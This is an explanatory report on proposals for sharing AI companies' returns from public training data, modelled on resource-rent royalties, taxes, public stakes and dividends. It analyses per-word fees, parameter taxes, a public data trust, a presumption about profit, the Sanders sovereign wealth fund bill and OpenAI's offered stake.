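# Sharing the returns from AI trained on public data: royalties, public stakes and dividends on the model of resource rents

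## What a resource rent is and how governments collect it

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on text, images, code and recordings that millions of people made. Some economists, lawyers and politicians conclude that these companies owe the public part of their profit, much as an oil company owes something to the state whose oil it pumps. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put this claim into a bill in June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Its findings describe AI as a public resource that draws its value from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, and state, "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, who has described the training material as the collective knowledge and experience of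 humanity.

In most countries the state owns underground resources on behalf of present and future citizens and charges companies to extract them. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012) reports that extractive industries account for over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and over a fifth in mining countries.

### Economic rent and resource rent

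Economic rent is the revenue left after all costs, including the normal return, which is the profit investors need to choose a project over other investments. Resource rent is economic rent that comes from control of a scarce natural resource.

Suppose an oil field yields 1 million barrels at a cost of $30 each, including exploration, wells, pumping and the normal return. At a price of $80 a barrel, the company sells the oil for $80 million, and the rent is the $50 million left after costs. The company would have drilled at a price of $30 a barrel, and it earns the other $50 because it has this field. A neighbour whose oil costs $60 a barrel to produce would earn a rent of only $20 a barrel.

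Firms in any industry can also earn more than the normal return for a time because they have a better technique or a stronger brand. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. It rewards an earlier idea or investment, so a heavy tax on it can discourage new ideas and investment.

The economists Boadway and Keen (2014), in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, argue that resource rents are relatively easy to tax because nature fixes the size of a deposit and nobody can move it to another country. A company that must pay the government half of a $50 million rent still earns more by pumping than by abandoning the deposit. In principle, a government could take nearly all of the rent without changing what the company does, but governments set rates well below that, partly because officials cannot see all of a company's costs.

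### Royalties and rent taxes

A royalty is a charge on each unit extracted or on gross revenue, and the company owes it whether or not it makes a profit. Most governments set it as a percentage of value, though some still charge a fixed sum per tonne for materials such as sand. Mining royalties are typically 2% to 10% of gross sales, according to *Designing and Implementing Production Sharing Contracts for the Mining Sector* (2022).

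Suppose the government charges the example field a royalty of 12.5%. At $80 a barrel it collects $10 million, a fifth of the rent. At $32 the rent shrinks to $2 million, but 12.5% of $32 million in sales is still $4 million. The company would fall $2 million short of its normal return, so the field closes, or never opens, and the government ends up with nothing. With the royalty in place the field needs a price of about $34.30 to cover its costs, where $30 would otherwise have been enough. (A company that has already paid for its wells may pump on for a while at $32, since it now weighs the price against running costs alone. The royalty then brings forward the day it stops.)

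Economists call a charge of this kind regressive because the government's share of the profit is highest where the profit is lowest. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (Benninger, Devlin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the IMF's work with its member countries, explains why governments still use royalties. The money arrives from the first day of production, and companies have fewer ways to avoid a charge on sales than a charge on profit. Officials mainly need to know a quantity and a price. The law has to fix where the government measures the price, because a mineral is worth more at the port than at the mine gate. The company alone bears the risk of cost overruns, but the state shares the risk of low prices, since its percentage then applies to a smaller sum.

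A severance tax is a tax on a resource when it is extracted. It can be calculated in exactly the same way as a royalty, and the risk falls in the same way. But a royalty goes to the owner of the resource as the price of access, while a state levies a severance tax under its general power to tax, whoever the owner is. In the United States, where private landowners often own the oil under their land, a company may pay a royalty to the landowner and a severance tax to the state on the same barrel.

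A rent tax falls only on profit above the normal return. With a 50% tax, the government collects $25 million from the example field when oil sells for $80. When oil sells for $32, the government collects $1 million, the company keeps the other $1 million on top of its normal return, and the field stays open.

Rent is hard to measure. To tax it year by year, officials would have to estimate how fast each machine wears out and what it costs to use up a barrel now instead of later. Boadway and Keen show that a tax on cash flow, meaning money in minus money out, is equivalent to a tax on rent over the life of a project and doesn't require those estimates. In the pure version, which economists call a Brown tax, the government also refunds its percentage of any loss. Such refunds are rare, though Norway refunds part of the cost of unsuccessful oil exploration. More often, the company carries its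 early losses forward and the law raises them each year by a set rate, called the uplift. With an uplift of 10%, $10 million spent on drilling this year counts as an $11 million deduction next year. If the uplift is too high, the company never owes the tax, and if it is too low, the tax reduces the company's normal return. The state takes on more risk under a rent tax than under a royalty, because it may wait years for its first payment and receives nothing from a field that only breaks even.

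Many governments combine a royalty with a rent tax. Benninger and colleagues see considerable appeal, for many countries, in using a royalty to guarantee some income, a rent tax to catch large profits, and the ordinary corporate income tax. The income tax sits between the other two because it allows for costs but also falls on the shareholders' normal return. If $4 of the field's $30 cost per barrel is that return, taxable profit at $32 is $6 million, and a 25% tax raises $1.5 million, leaving the field only just viable.

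Another reason to mix instruments, according to Boadway and Keen, is that a company knows its own costs better than any tax office. They also find that a government has reason to abandon its announced royalty rates once the company has sunk its money, and that a rent tax avoids this problem.

### Auctions, public stakes, funds and dividends

A government can also sell the right to drill. Suppose that bidders think prices of $80 and $32 equally likely. The rent will then be either $50 million or $2 million, $26 million on average, and the winning bid should come close to that average if several informed companies compete. The state keeps the payment whatever the price turns out to be. The winner bears all the risk, gaining or losing $24 million, so cautious companies will bid less. The payment does not lead the company to close the field at $32, because the money is already spent and the company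 still earns more by pumping.

A public stake, meaning shares in a company held on behalf of the public, makes the state a part-owner. The state's risk depends on how it pays for the shares. With a working interest, as the oil industry calls it, the state pays its share of the costs as they fall due. For half of the example field it would put in $15 million and, at $80 a barrel, receive $40 million from sales. The $25 million difference equals what the 50% rent tax would have raised. At $20 a barrel, the state would lose $5 million. With a carried interest, the private partner advances the state's share of the development costs and recovers it, usually with interest, from the state's share of later output. Free equity is a stake for which the state pays nothing. It can deter investment much as a royalty does. If half of the field's $6 million profit at $32 a barrel went to the state, investors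 would give up $3 million, more than the field's $2 million rent. Benninger and colleagues note that such stakes are rarely free, since the state often has to lower its other charges to get them.

The U.S. Senate bill would create something close to free equity. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue new voting shares to the Treasury, for nothing in exchange, until it held half of all their shares. The levy would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, so it would also fall on future investment.

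The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders states in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. This is true in that the Treasury would have put in no cash, but the public's half would lose value along with everyone else's. In an opinion article, *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that a government that owns so much of an industry has a reason to make sure it never fails. The bill forbids using the fund's own money to rescue a failing firm, but the government could still use other federal money.

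The choice of instrument can matter less than it seems. The IMF's *Template to Collect Data on Government Revenues from Natural Resources* treats taxes and royalties on state-owned resources as having the same economic substance, and where a public enterprise extracts the resource, the government may receive the money as dividends. Some states do not use the tax-and-royalty model. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's technical guide, *Precept 4. Fiscal regimes and contract terms*, describes production sharing, in which the company recovers its costs from part of the oil and splits the rest with the state, and service contracts, in which the state pays the company a fee for its work.

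A resource fund is a state-owned investment fund fed by oil, gas or mineral revenue, like those in Norway and Alaska. It turns temporary income into lasting income but does not raise money itself. If the state put its $25 million into a fund and spent 5% of the value each year, the rate in the Senate bill, it would have $1.25 million a year for as long as the investments earned that much. The state's income would then depend on the value of the fund's investments instead of the price of oil, and a manager could spread that risk over many industries and countries. The bill's fund would start with only AI shares, and payments to the public could not force it to sell them, so its value would rise and fall with one industry. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) objects to the model on broader grounds, arguing that technology companies are by nature very different from the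 industries that usually feed such funds.

A dividend is an equal cash payment from public revenue to every resident or citizen. (A company's payment to its shareholders is a company dividend.) With 100,000 residents, the $25 million would come to $250 each if the state paid it out at once, or $12.50 a year through the fund. A dividend is a way to spend revenue, so it can be funded by any of the charges above. It also passes rises and falls in revenue on to households. By the Senate bill's figures, Alaska's payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

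### Training data and public data

In the AI case, the resource is training data. To build a language model, developers gather a vast body of text, cut it into short pieces and have a computer predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the next predictions are slightly better. Training leaves the developer with a set of parameters shaped by the text, but does not use up the text itself.

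Developers buy or commission some of this material, and they generate some of it with other models. Public data is the part that they can obtain without buying it, and it comes with very different legal strings:

- Authors release some works under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse them on stated terms, such as naming the author. Wikipedia and much open-source software fall here.
- Works in the public domain have no copyright, either because it has expired or because the law never granted any.
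- News articles, blogs, photographs and much else on the web are free to view and still under copyright.
- User activity includes posts, comments, reviews and ratings. Some of it is open to any visitor. A platform keeps the rest to itself, and a platform that also builds AI can use it without paying anyone.

The word "public" therefore describes access. It settles nothing about ownership.

Oil, unlike data, is also a rival good, since a barrel that one refinery burns is gone for every other. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A thousand developers can train on the same encyclopedia article and it will be as complete as before. The owner of a non-rival good can still charge for it by restricting access with a password or a copyright claim. Benninger and colleagues justify royalties both as a payment to the owner for access and as a minimum price for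 using up something finite. The second reason does not apply to copying a web page, which uses up nothing.

### Five positions on AI revenue

Supporters of a royalty would charge AI companies a percentage of revenue, or a fee per unit of output, for building on public data, whether or not the companies make a profit. Sanders and others would rather have the public own shares, so that the public's income grows with the value of the companies. A third group sees no need to charge for the data and would tax AI profits like other profits, at higher rates if necessary. Opponents of any charge argue that what is open to everyone should be open to AI developers too, and that a levy would make useful products more expensive or delay them. Many writers, artists and publishers dispute that the money belongs to the public, because they hold the copyright in much of the material and want the companies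 to pay them.

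## The case for a royalty on AI built from public data

Supporters of a royalty begin with how much AI companies depend on other people's work. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, argue that without the public's writing and photographs the companies "would have nothing to sell". Synthetic (machine-generated) data would cost a fortune to produce in the same quantity and would almost certainly give worse results. The companies took the public's work without asking and kept the proceeds. Raghavan and Schneier compare the public to the residents of Alaska, who receive a yearly oil dividend.

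People cannot collect this royalty individually. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, point out that a person who withdraws a few posts from a training set of trillions of words makes no noticeable difference to the model, so a developer has no reason to pay for them. The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) compares one person's data to a single seam on a factory-made shirt, which has no buyer until the shirt is assembled. Both groups conclude that the public has to set a price together. Raghavan and Schneier would also pay everyone the same amount, because no one can trace which person's words shaped a given answer, and paying per contribution would reward people for producing large amounts of worthless text.

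Chan and colleagues argue that AI can run down the supply of public data, even though copying a web page uses nothing up. When a chatbot answers a question, the reader no longer visits the site the answer came from. The site loses advertising income, its contributors lose their audience, and fewer people write new pages. The developer keeps the revenue while others bear the cost of producing the data, so a royalty would pay to maintain the supply. Chan and colleagues made this forecast in early 2023, without measuring any loss of traffic or writing.

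The tax lawyer Leahey (2024) argues in *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* that taxing profits is not enough. Microsoft did not write Windows out of Stephen King's novels and millions of code projects, he says, so society is due more from Google's Gemini model than from Windows. This exaggerates the difference, since the programmers of Windows also learned from public books and research. A better argument is that a royalty would collect money sooner than a profits tax. The Working Group observed that companies that rely on data tend to pursue market share for years while reporting little profit.

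Some American politicians use similar terms to make a different case, based on the prospect of mass job losses. Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress in New York (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Both plans respond to expected job losses, which would be a reason to act even if a company had bought all its training data. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists taxes on data separately from taxes on AI revenue and on tokens.

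### A fee on each word

Any charge for public data requires deciding who pays and what to measure. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, ask whether the payer should be the company that trains a model or the company that sells a product built on it, and how officials would count the data inside a model. Raghavan and Schneier would avoid counting data by charging for output, starting at $0.001 per generated word, with similar fees for images.

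Under the policy text that Raghavan and Schneier published with their essay, the developer pays even when another firm runs the model or the product is free. The fee applies to organisations with more than $10 million a year in revenue, counting any parent company. Foreign organisations pay whatever their size, so that companies cannot avoid the fee by moving abroad. Companies would send the money each month to a fund at the U.S. Department of Commerce, which would keep at most 1% for administration and distribute the rest every quarter in equal shares to American adults. A product is exempt only if all its data is private and the creators agreed to AI use when they made it. The full fee therefore applies if the training set includes even one public web page, or a newspaper archive that a company licenses years after the reporters wrote it.

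In return, the company receives a compulsory licence, a permission that owners cannot refuse, to train on public data. This licence seems to add little. Raghavan and Schneier would leave copyright law in place and confine their policy to fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The company needs no licence if training is fair use, and the licence would not stop a copyright owner from suing if it isn't.

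The fee, which Raghavan and Schneier call tiny, comes to $1,000 per million words. Developers charge by the token, and OpenAI estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the fee is about $750 per million tokens. The table compares this with the 2023 price that Chan and colleagues recorded and with late-2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, OpenAI's list for its cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

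| Model | Price per million output tokens | Fee as a multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | $2 | 375 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | 19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 1,500 |

Raghavan and Schneier expected that people would still use AI even if the fee were 100 times the cost of generating the text, because human writers cost far more. That is right for some work, such as a 1,000-word legal memo, where a lawyer would hardly notice an extra dollar. But suppose a company has a model write 100-word summaries of 100,000 customer emails. The fee would be $10,000, while generating the text would cost about $7 on GPT-6 Luna or about $530 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Most companies would give up that kind of work or look for a model not subject to the fee.

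Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills this hidden text as output. Raghavan and Schneier would charge wherever a model first produces tokens, which seems to include this reasoning. If officials charged only for the visible answer and a model wrote ten words of reasoning for each visible word, the fee on GPT-6.2 Astra would fall to 1.7 times the price of the output, which would still more than double the bill.

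Raghavan and Schneier promise each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. At $0.001 a word, $200 requires 200,000 generated words for every recipient, or about 550 a day. Companies might produce that much at current prices, but the fee would raise those prices. The money would have to come largely from customers, because no company that sells a million tokens for $40 can absorb a $750 fee on them. Heavy users of AI would then be paying light users, whereas Raghavan and Schneier promise a share in the companies' profits.

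A lower fee would solve part of the problem. A royalty of 12.5%, the rate on the example oil field, would be $5 per million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 1/150 of Raghavan and Schneier's figure. But $5 would be ten times the price of GPT-6 Luna. A fixed charge per word, like a fixed charge per tonne of sand, does not depend on the value of what is being charged for, and it becomes a larger share of the price each time developers cut their prices. The policy text lets the Commerce Department raise the fees but does not provide for lowering them.

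### A tax on parameters

Leahey proposes that developers pay a severance tax on the number of parameters in their models. He compares each parameter to a barrel of oil, describing it as a fraction of human knowledge that the developer has extracted. The money would go into a national wealth fund, which could support projects such as broadband.

He suggests starting at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but those rates would raise far less. For a model with one trillion parameters, the royalty would be $10,000 at a millionth of a penny each and $10 at a billionth. To collect $10 million from that model, the government would need a rate of a thousandth of a penny.

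The tax rate is easy to raise, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much public data a developer uses. Developers choose that number before training begins, and it does not grow as the model learns from more text. If two companies train on the same 10 trillion words, one with 100 billion parameters and the other with a trillion, the second would owe ten times as much tax for the same data. Developers do tend to scale up models and datasets together to get the best results, but a substantial tax would weaken that link. A developer could build a smaller model and train it for longer, or delete parameters that matter little. It could also train a huge model in private, have a small one learn to imitate its answers, and sell only the small one. Unless the tax also covered the private model, the developer would pay less while using just as much public data.

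Officials would also need the parameter count, which companies often keep secret. Anthropic, for example, did not disclose the number of parameters in Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tax authority could demand the figure in confidence, so the larger difficulty is that a parameter is an engineering unit only loosely connected to what the public supplied. Leahey (2026) has since mocked the unit in Senator Mark Kelly's AI tax bill, which prices "computational processing" in blocks of 10 kilobytes of data, but Leahey's own tax has much the same weakness.

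### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a national, public data trust, a legal body whose trustees manage data on behalf of other people. The trust would crawl the web, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, then clean and document the data and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue their models earn. Chan and colleagues do not propose a percentage, which the trust would negotiate. Royalties from an image model might fund grants to artists, following the example of a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs. As models took over more kinds of work, the money could go to more of the public. Some of it would fund the trust itself, so that the trust did not depend on the government of the day.

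Their proposal also covers data that crawlers cannot reach, such as the enormous amounts of user data that Google, Meta and other platforms hold. The trust could invite users to transfer their data or, more drastically, the government could order the platforms to hand it over.

Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping unworkable, partly because researchers and archivists scrape too. The trust therefore has to check that a developer who signs up uses the trust's data and nothing else. They propose several tests:

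- **Planted signatures.** The trust hides pairs of phrases in the data. A model that has learned from the trust's copy should respond to one phrase with its secret partner. Earlier experiments on image models showed that altering 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to plant a response. But a developer could train on the trust's copy and on its own crawl, and the model would still pass.
- **Replayed training.** The developer hands over snapshots of the model from different points in training, with a record of the data it used in between. The trust checks that the first snapshot is random, picks a few intervals and repeats them. If it arrives at clearly different parameters, it rejects the record. Repeating every interval would cost as much as the original training, and in 2023 no method of choosing a few came with a formal guarantee against forgery.
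- **Matching the product.** A cloud provider compares a digital fingerprint of the model on sale with that of the model the trust checked. If the developer uses its own computers and nobody else can see the final parameters, Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little.

Developers would need a reason to accept all this. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could get a consumer label like Fair Trade, save money on data collection, and, if the law let the trust license pages without an open licence, gain protection from lawsuits. That protection could be valuable, though the trust would be selling permission that belongs to writers and publishers. Large developers already have their own copies of the web, which the trust can't take back, so its bargaining power would come mostly from a law requiring its authorisation for commercial training. Chan and colleagues also expected models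 to get better at generating training data, which would weaken the trust further, so they urged governments to create it early.

### A presumption about profit

In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) argues that every powerful AI system so far has needed huge amounts of human data. He therefore proposes that the tax office presume part of an AI company's profit comes from the commons unless the company shows otherwise.

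Vincent's idea grew out of earlier work in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom called for a "data dividend" in 2019. Vincent and a group of scholars and practitioners wrote the *Data Dividends Working Paper*, and the Berggruen Institute published a later version, *A Data Dividend that Works*, in 2021. The group proposed a tax on "data dependence", measured by the number of Californians whose data a company stores. Companies with more users would fall into higher brackets and pay tax on the revenue they earn in the state. A car dealer with a customer list would owe nothing, while a large social network would owe a great deal. A simpler version would charge a flat rate to any company that met thresholds like those in the state's privacy law, such as $25 million in revenue. The group left the rates for later research and wanted to spend the money on public goods such as education and public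 wifi.

The number of users is a reasonable proxy for a social network's data, but a poor one for a company that trains on the open web, which can use all of Wikipedia before it has a single customer. Vincent now proposes measuring an AI system's capability instead, and presuming that more capable systems depend more on public data.

In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in economic rent. The law presumes that 50% of it comes from the commons, so $5 billion is taxable. The company then shows that it licensed or otherwise fairly obtained half of the data that matters to the system's abilities, and the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, chosen only for illustration, the bill would drop from $1.5 billion to $750 million. Vincent treats the 50% as a placeholder, and defending any particular share would require a way to value data.

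To earn the reduction, a company would list its datasets, prove how it acquired each one, and record how much it used each in training. It would also run experiments to show which data produced which abilities, for example by training a version of the model without one dataset and measuring which abilities get worse. The tax authority would set the rules, independent auditors would judge the evidence, and courts would settle disputes.

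Vincent also lists rules against avoidance:

- Synthetic data would carry the history of the models and data behind it. Otherwise a company could have one model read the web, write new text, and call that text its own.
- Officials would scrutinise licences between related companies, as they already do with prices inside multinational groups. A platform could otherwise "license" its users' posts to its own AI subsidiary.
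- The tax would follow the place where the company sells its product, so training the model abroad would not help.
- A company could not escape by releasing a model openly and then earning money from a closed product built on it.

This is a rent tax, so it would spare a company that barely breaks even, but it would collect nothing from a company that spends everything it earns on the next model. The Working Group had chosen revenue as the base for that reason.

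The presumption also has trouble separating data from skill. Two companies might train on the same text, but the one with better engineers would build the more capable system, and Vincent's method would presume that it had drawn more on the commons. He replies that he would tax only capability that a company cannot explain, but the experiments that could explain it are expensive and, as he admits, attribution will always be imperfect. If the incentive works as he hopes, companies will buy more licences, and the money will go to the owners of data instead of the public. Vincent welcomes that result, but it could leave little tax revenue to fund a dividend.

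### Avoidance, small developers and open models

The base on which a royalty or tax is charged matters more than its justification. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of output at $40 per million tokens, all from one model with a trillion parameters, and earns $100 million in economic rent. The table uses a 5% royalty for the data trust and a 30% tax for Vincent's plan, since neither proposal sets a rate.

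| Design | Charging base | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and Schneier | Words of output | $18.75 billion a year |
| Leahey, at a millionth of a penny | Parameters | $10,000 per model |
| Chan and colleagues, at 5% | Revenue | $50 million a year |
| Vincent, with half the data accounted for | Presumed share of rent | $7.5 million a year |

Revenue is the easiest of these bases to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. Some of it can still go uncounted when a company puts a chatbot inside an office suite and books the income as ordinary software sales. Words are easy to count on a company's own servers, and the rules on parent companies and foreign firms would stop the simplest ways of avoiding the per-word fee. Vincent's tax would require the most work from officials, who must measure capability, rent and the origin of the data, and a mistake in any of these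 would change the amount owed.

Under Raghavan and Schneier's threshold, an American start-up with $9.9 million of revenue pays nothing, but one just past $10 million owes a fee many times larger than its sales. A Canadian student who offered a model to Americans would not be exempt. Leahey mentions no exemption. At the rate needed to raise substantial revenue, a university would pay $1 million for a research model with 100 billion parameters, even if it earned nothing from the model. Chan and colleagues would leave small teams alone, partly because nobody could track them, and a clean public dataset might help those teams compete. Vincent wants protection for small and non-profit projects. Without it, his tax would favour the largest companies, which can best afford to retrain models for the auditors.

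Open models, whose parameters anyone may download, are the hardest case. Under the per-word fee, a large company that published one would owe money on every word that strangers generated with it, on computers the company cannot monitor. A model from a small American team would be exempt, and with a markup of 19 times or more on the alternatives, customers would have a strong reason to switch to it. An open model could take customers from a company that pays the royalty without being the best, but Chan and colleagues gave open models low priority because they expected them to stay behind the best private ones. They also note that a company could give its scraped data to a non-profit and have it train the model. Vincent's approach handles open models better because it would not tax the release, only whoever makes money from the model afterwards.

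## The case for a public stake in AI companies

A public stake avoids the hardest part of a royalty, which is choosing what to charge for. The government takes a fraction of a company's shares, so it does not have to count words, parameters or datasets. A stake also leaves the price of AI unchanged, because the company's owners bear the cost instead of its customers.

With a stake, the public also gains if AI companies become much more valuable. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and earns no profit, because it spends all its income on the next model. Five years later it still earns no profit, but investors value it at $1 trillion. A tax on profit would have raised nothing, while a 5% stake would have grown from $5 billion to $50 billion. Sanders made a similar argument in the Senate on June 1, 2026, when he called the companies' stock "far more valuable" than their profits, as Leddy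 reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The stake does not create extra money, because investors pay for a share in expectation of future profits, and a profits tax would collect from those same profits later. But shares give the public its claim before a later Congress can lower the tax rate or the company can move its profits abroad.

A stake can also work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that sell it will probably be worth a great deal, and the public's shares will be worth most when people most need the money. If the technology disappoints, the shares lose value but more people keep their jobs. The insurance fails if the gains go to companies the public has no shares in, such as foreign developers or firms that use AI to cut their own costs.

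Shares can also carry votes, which would give the government a say in what AI companies build, while a tax would only raise money. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

Without a price for the data, the size of the stake is arbitrary. Sanders asks for 50% and OpenAI has reportedly offered 5%, and neither derives the figure from what public data contributed.

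### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The findings of the U.S. Senate bill call AI a public resource and accuse a small number of oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists, teachers and ordinary citizens. But the levy does not depend on how a company obtained its training data, so a company that had bought all of it would owe as much as one that had scraped the web.

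The bill's $200 million threshold counts gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, AI services and advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A chip designer above the threshold would owe half of its shares even if it had never trained a model. Companies under common control have to add their receipts together, so a business could not avoid the threshold by splitting into small subsidiaries.

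A covered company with 100 shares outstanding must issue 100 more to the Treasury, which then holds half of the 200. An investor who owned 10 shares still has 10, but they are now 5% of the company instead of 10%. The Treasury receives half of every class of share, so a company cannot satisfy the levy with non-voting stock. The bill also overrides any limit on new shares in the company's charter. With exactly half of the votes, the Treasury can block a decision that needs a majority but cannot force one through. If a company underpays, the bill raises the rate to 60%, which would mean 150 new shares instead of 100.

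To keep the levy on AI alone, the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, would make each covered company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The AI company could then not lend to other businesses, own shares in them, or share joint ventures or directors with them. No company in another line of business could own part of it, so on a literal reading a software company would have to sell its shares in an AI lab. Ninety days is very little time, and the AI business would be hard to separate at a company like Google, which uses its models in its search engine.

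Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience in fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. The majority party's leaders would write the lists and have to consult a senior member of the minority for only five of the seven seats, although the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes the lists as bipartisan. The bill limits each party to four commissioners. Commissioners could not own AI shares, have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

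The commission would vote the public's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. These directors would have to advance five goals, which do not include profit: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Voting to keep workers whom a model could replace would be what Sanders intends, but it might reduce the value of the fund that pays the dividend.

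Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill seems to make this difficult. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, and telling two rival labs to delay their next models by six months looks like such coordination. If the commission delayed only one lab, that lab would lose customers to the other.

### What the payments would come to

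Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow up to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million residents. The bill permits paying this money out as a dividend, but Congress would have to approve it and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

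Payments are not allowed to force the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, as Sanders told reporters. He acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. A company pays all holders of the same class of share alike, so the covered companies would have to distribute $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion, with the other half going to private shareholders. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $200 a person.

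The commission could close that gap in two ways. Its directors could press for larger company dividends, which would leave the companies less money for research and new data centres. It could also sell some shares, since the bill bars only sales needed to fund a payment, but each sale would reduce its voting power.

Smaller stakes yield much smaller payments. The payments in the table are a 5% yearly draw on each stake, assuming the cash is available. Sanders's estimate implies that the covered companies are worth $14 trillion in total, the figure used in the last two rows.

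| Stake | Value of the stake | Yearly draw | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| 5% of all covered companies, at $14 trillion | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 50% of all covered companies, at $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 |

For 5% stakes to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $136 trillion.

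### OpenAI's offer and the White House

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in its April 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. AI companies would donate shares to the fund, which would pass the gains on to citizens, including those who own no investments. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders at a meeting in June that he too wanted the public to own part of the companies but could not support a 50% stake.

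In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested a 5% public stake in the company. At its March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). If OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, an investor's 10% holding would fall to 9.5%. The plan assumed that other AI companies would give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that none of those named had indicated they would.

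A source described the talks as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or into some other vehicle. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the plan a "political move" to win favour with the administration. OpenAI did have a reason to seek favour, because the White House was then deciding when it could release its most powerful models. (A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a conflict of interest of its own.)

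President Trump had already taken up the idea. In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry, and that this "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

Trump called for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create one. Federal agencies have instead bought stakes in individual companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025. The best-known is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose by nearly 400% in the following year. Supporters of public stakes have this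 kind of gain in mind, but chip stocks in general rose strongly over the same period, and one success is little evidence of how the other 29 deals have performed. Income from these holdings goes to the government with no set purpose, so the public receives no dividend.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes in AI companies for their civic benefits, which they argue critics overlook. Those benefits depend on how much say the public gets.

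### Anthropic's policy options and its voting rules

The Senate bill names Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's published policy options did include "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". The company later argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give each person their own investments, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. A government would find it harder to divert money from personal accounts than from a single fund, but no commission could vote millions of small holdings as a block. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more weight on taxes in a June 2026 essay. He suggested paying for long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and mentioned capital accounts as another possibility.

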